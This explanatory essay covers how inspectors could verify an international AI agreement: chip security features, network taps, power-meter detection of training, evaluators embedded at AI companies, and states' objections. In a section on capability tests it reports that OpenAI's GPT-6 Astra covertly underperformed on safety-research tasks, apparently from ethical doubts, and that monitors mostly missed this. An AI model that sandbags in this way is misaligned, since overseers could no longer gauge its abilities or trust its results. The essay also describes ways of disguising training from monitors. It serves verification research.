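A state is more likely to admit inspectors if it has already agreed to mutual inspections with its rivals than if a rival is threatening sabotage. No such agreement exists for AI, but three proposals set out how inspectors might work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses which agreements states could check today and which would need years of preparation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the MIRI draft whose limit on unregistered chips Rahman tested.

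### The six layers

In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, the host state first declares which large groups of AI chips it has and what it used them for, including the code, data and model weights. Inspectors then have to establish four things: that the host really did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that the declared sites did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared sites. A cheating state has to defeat only one of these checks, so they want several "layers" of verification, each covering all four.

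| Layer | What inspectors would get | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | a signed record of what each chip ran | early versions exist but are probably breakable |
| Network taps | samples of the data passing between chips | needs development |
| Physical sensors, plus re-runs of declared work | an estimate of total computing, and a check on declared jobs | needs development |
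| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | could start soon |
| Interviews | answers, and contradictions between them | could start soon |
| National intelligence | whatever spies and interception find | in use already |

Inspectors would learn the most from the chip layer, because at every other layer they have to infer from outside what the chips did. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could log every job and sign the log with a secret key inside the chip, so that the host could not forge or drop an entry. But the host has the chip in its own building and can attack it for years, and such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and by Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing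 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a random sample of the data moving between chips, and analysts compare it with what the declared job should have sent. The fastest connections run through hardware packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware to allow a complete tap. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some simpler devices after several months of concentrated work, whereas new chip features would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips.

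Re-running a sample of declared jobs, which Scher and Thiergart also proposed, needs computers that both sides trust, so the two states could build a small data centre together. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers so that they could trust the results. The host would guard the outer room, search everyone who left, and limit the output, perhaps to a single "yes" or "no". To stop the host from swapping in harmless-looking data afterwards, its own data centres would send the inspectors a short code for each job as it ran. Only the same data can reproduce the code, which reveals nothing about the data itself.

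The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a host would have to keep many people quiet. But Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is too unreliable to support an agreement on its own. Automated research will also reduce the number of people who know about a project.

Site visits can also begin at once if the host allows them. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and, as nuclear inspectors do, check the plans of new buildings for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues treat these visits as a supplement, because inspectors can see what is in a room but not what the chips are computing.

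Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. If states began now, they could do it by the end of 2031. If AI beats top experts before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it might, the first inspectors would have to rely mostly on counting chips and talking to people.

### How MIRI's draft would use inspectors

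Scher and colleagues would start inspections before the technology was ready, giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Better security features could later replace some of the inspectors. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also requires any group of chips above the 16-chip limit to be kept in a monitored facility.

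With fixed limits, inspectors mostly don't have to judge how close a project is to superintelligence, because a state that exceeds a limit is in breach however far it is from finishing. The upper limit on training compute is about 500 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But the draft agreement lets people keep using existing models, many of which were trained with more compute than the limit allows, and somebody might improve one of them with better methods and very little compute.

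The draft therefore restricts research into better methods too. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes interviews practical. Two hundred interviewers, each holding one interview a week, could see 10,000 people every year. Inspectors would also check that the permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research and might show how far that research had got. But a careful builder would keep its best methods out of any run that inspectors were watching.

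Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then. They also warned that advances in AI would weaken it, and AI has advanced rapidly in the year since.

### Recognising training from its power draw

An inspector who cannot trust the host's chips, software or staff might still trust a meter on the power cable. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could reveal a training run in a data centre whose operator claimed it was only serving users. In ordinary training, all the chips compute at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Chips that serve users have no shared cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

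The rhythm of training wanders as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a moving signal. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then searches for a path from frame to frame that stays on a strong rhythm without jumping about:

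score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ 36.

The method reports a large training run if the best path scores above about 0.91. The researchers chose that threshold so that only 1% of recordings without such a run would exceed it.

The researchers simulated all the recordings. For each setting, they generated 200 in which a training run dominated the site and 200 in which serving users did, both with some smaller training jobs in the background. The method caught every run whose rhythm was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% of those with the most erratic rhythm. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of the moderately wandering ones. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, which is a modest requirement.

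The researchers then tried eight ways in which a host might disguise training. Only one worked often, and its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute recordings. Inspectors would watch for longer, though, and a test that accumulated evidence over a day caught 87% of these disguised runs. Watching for more than a day would hardly help catch the rest, because the evidence did not build up at all in about one run in eight. In a small real training experiment, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%.

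The daily test raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. If inspectors restarted it every day at 96 sites, the number in Epoch AI's database, they would get about one false alarm a week, which they could easily investigate.

Detecting training from power use will probably be harder in real data centres. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to devise their own model of serving users and could not check it against a real site. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of requests together, also produces a rhythm in power use, as do the power controls on some chips. Equipment that smooths a site's demand for the grid could hide the signal unless inspectors put the meter between that equipment and the chips. Many sites would also be allowed to do some training, and the meter cannot show whether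 a rhythm comes from a permitted run or a forbidden one.

### Measuring how much computing took place

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing a site did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a perfect meter would fail to rule out. The energy a chip uses for one operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the data, so inspectors cannot know exactly how much energy the declared work should have taken. In simplified form,

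most hidden work = (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation.

Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, a host could hide undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than the type the host declared. Inspectors with only a meter can therefore rule out almost nothing. Under the strictest conditions the researchers considered, where inspectors could re-run the declared work and measure its energy, the figure fell to 5.9%.

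Even 5.9% is a lot of computing at a large site. If the result carried over to a site with a million H100-equivalents, slightly smaller than Colossus 2, the work that inspectors could not rule out over 100 days would be

0.059 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about as many as Grok 4's entire training run. This is a worst case, but it means that inspectors could not use power readings alone to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at such a site.

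Sensors on individual chips give clearer evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one Nvidia H200 chip. The method learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything different, so inspectors do not have to guess how a host might cheat. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

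That is an excellent result for one chip running a small model. But at the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a sample of the chips or respond only when many chips raised an alarm at once.

Kimpson also found that the method depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one permitted task, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the host does it, so the mistake is obvious. But if the host corrupts the recordings, the monitor can fail to detect training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely, which again requires the host's cooperation.

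### Why computing records do not show nearness

If all these inspection methods worked perfectly, inspectors could certify how much compute a state had used and roughly how it had divided that compute between training, experiments and serving users. As DeepSeek's V3 showed, they would also need to know how good the state's AI development methods were to estimate when it would reach superintelligence.

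Power readings may also miss the start of automated AI research, the most important change near the end of a project. This research consists partly of running many copies of a finished model, and the power use may look the same whether the copies are writing research code or answering customers. Re-running a sample of the work on trusted machines could reveal the difference, because those machines would have the actual requests.

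A high score on a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that scores low may have it too. Harack and colleagues point out that users often go on discovering what a model can do for months after its release, so a test gives only a lower limit on its abilities. Inspectors could therefore certify that a project had reached at least a certain level, but they could not assure a worried rival that it had gone no further.

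The model that inspectors test may not be the builder's best. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the tested model's code and weights match those from a declared training run or those the builder is using in practice. That would prevent a simple substitution, but a better model might still exist at an undeclared site. Several models working together may also do things that none can do alone, so testing each one separately could understate what the project can do.

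A model can also perform below its ability without anyone noticing. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes an example. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as research into making AI more capable, but only about 10% on matching tasks presented as safety research. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model by more than a third. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company did not find the exact cause.

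This happened during research rather than an inspection, so it does not show that models hide their abilities from inspectors. But OpenAI had complete access to the model and its training. Inspectors with a few weeks and a fixed set of tests would be more likely to miss such a gap, especially if the builder wanted a low score.

Harack and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Inspectors could use the builder's method to train several small models on known data and measure how quickly scores rise with model size. If the large model scored far below the trend, the builder would have to explain why. The experiment would also show how good the method is, which is much of what outsiders need to know to judge how close the project is to completion, and what the builder would least like to reveal.

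Inspectors can certify even less about purpose. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements about intentions from their study because a state can verify only what it can observe.

### What evaluators inside the companies have learned

The closest thing to resident AI inspectors are the outside evaluators now working at American AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

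METR's results so far are the best evidence that inside access helps inspectors judge how close a project is to completion. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic two months after Epoch AI's tests of public models had shown none, and outsiders might have taken months longer to notice it. But METR's estimates of the size of the acceleration varied widely, even though Anthropic cooperated.

These arrangements also depend on the consent of the party being inspected, which would matter more between rivals. An evaluator who can inspect only what was agreed may never learn of a project outside that scope. A foreign government reading METR's published report would have missed much of what it most needed, because Anthropic had redacted it. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a research paper but could use up much of a detection window of only a few months.

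A company can also show METR its results without handing them to a competitor. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at Huawei, would come from a country that might want the company's secrets for its own project. Either inspector would probably get less access, and less candour from staff, than METR does.

### What a state could reasonably object to

The most serious objection to inspection is that inspectors might steal model weights or research secrets. Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues both answer that machines could do most of the checking and report only the result. Limiting how much information leaves the room makes it very hard to steal a large file such as model weights, but a few words about a new training method could be worth almost as much. Baker and colleagues note that if human inspectors had to see the details, the parties might go as far as physically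 isolating inspectors who volunteered for it.

Inspectors could also use their tests to spy. Harack and colleagues describe a secret test that checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result might reveal a weakness in the host's defences, yet the test would look like part of a routine evaluation. They suggest that neutral countries could examine the tests first. The host would also worry that the sensors might contain hidden transmitters. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use sensors of the same simple, published design and that the host take apart a random sample.

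Rivals could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states can sometimes accept it. It may be harder to accept if rivals have announced that they will sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could put chips in movable containers, with monitoring equipment inside but no precise public location. This might satisfy inspectors, but the containers would look like a covert project to a satellite analyst who was not told about the arrangement.

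Another proposal is to let inspectors check some sensitive work only after an agreed delay, when its secrets have lost their value. A six-month delay might protect a military operation, but if automated research has shortened the last stage of a project to six months, the inspectors would get the evidence only after the project had finished.

The sovereignty objection is partly about who can shut down the chips. Some designs would make chips stop working unless they kept receiving permission, which would turn a verification system into a means of control. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Under MIRI's draft, the concern applies especially to smaller states, because the governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China. These two rivals could change the inspection rules without the other countries that had accepted them.

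### What a refusal proves

A state with nothing to hide about superintelligence might refuse an inspection for any of these reasons. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his personal security worked and that foreign powers would use this to attack his regime.

A state that has promised to admit inspectors breaks that promise by turning them away, even if it is hiding nothing. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, and could also presume that the state is hiding a more serious one, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. This rule is sensible because otherwise every cheating state would refuse inspection. The presumption can justify a penalty, but it does not prove that a secret project exists.

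An agreement does make refusals better evidence, because it gives innocent states a reason to accept. Suppose a watcher begins with a 2% suspicion. Without an agreement, 80% of guilty states and 60% of innocent ones might refuse a visit, and a refusal would raise the suspicion only to

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 2.6%.

If 60% of guilty signatories and 5% of innocent ones refused a visit they had promised to allow, a refusal would raise it to

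(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why refusing an inspection under an agreement deserves a quick response, even though it is far from proof of guilt. Accepting an inspection doesn't prove innocence either, as the regular inspections in Iraq before 1991 showed.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to respond to doubtful evidence, from asking for clarification and investigating one site more closely to demanding that the state temporarily switch off some of its chips. A temporary shutdown seems especially suitable when a state refuses to let inspectors in. A state protecting military secrets could keep them out while the argument continues and lose some computing, but a builder close to superintelligence would lose the time it was trying to gain. Inspectors could confirm from outside the building that its power use had dropped, but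 only at sites they already knew about.
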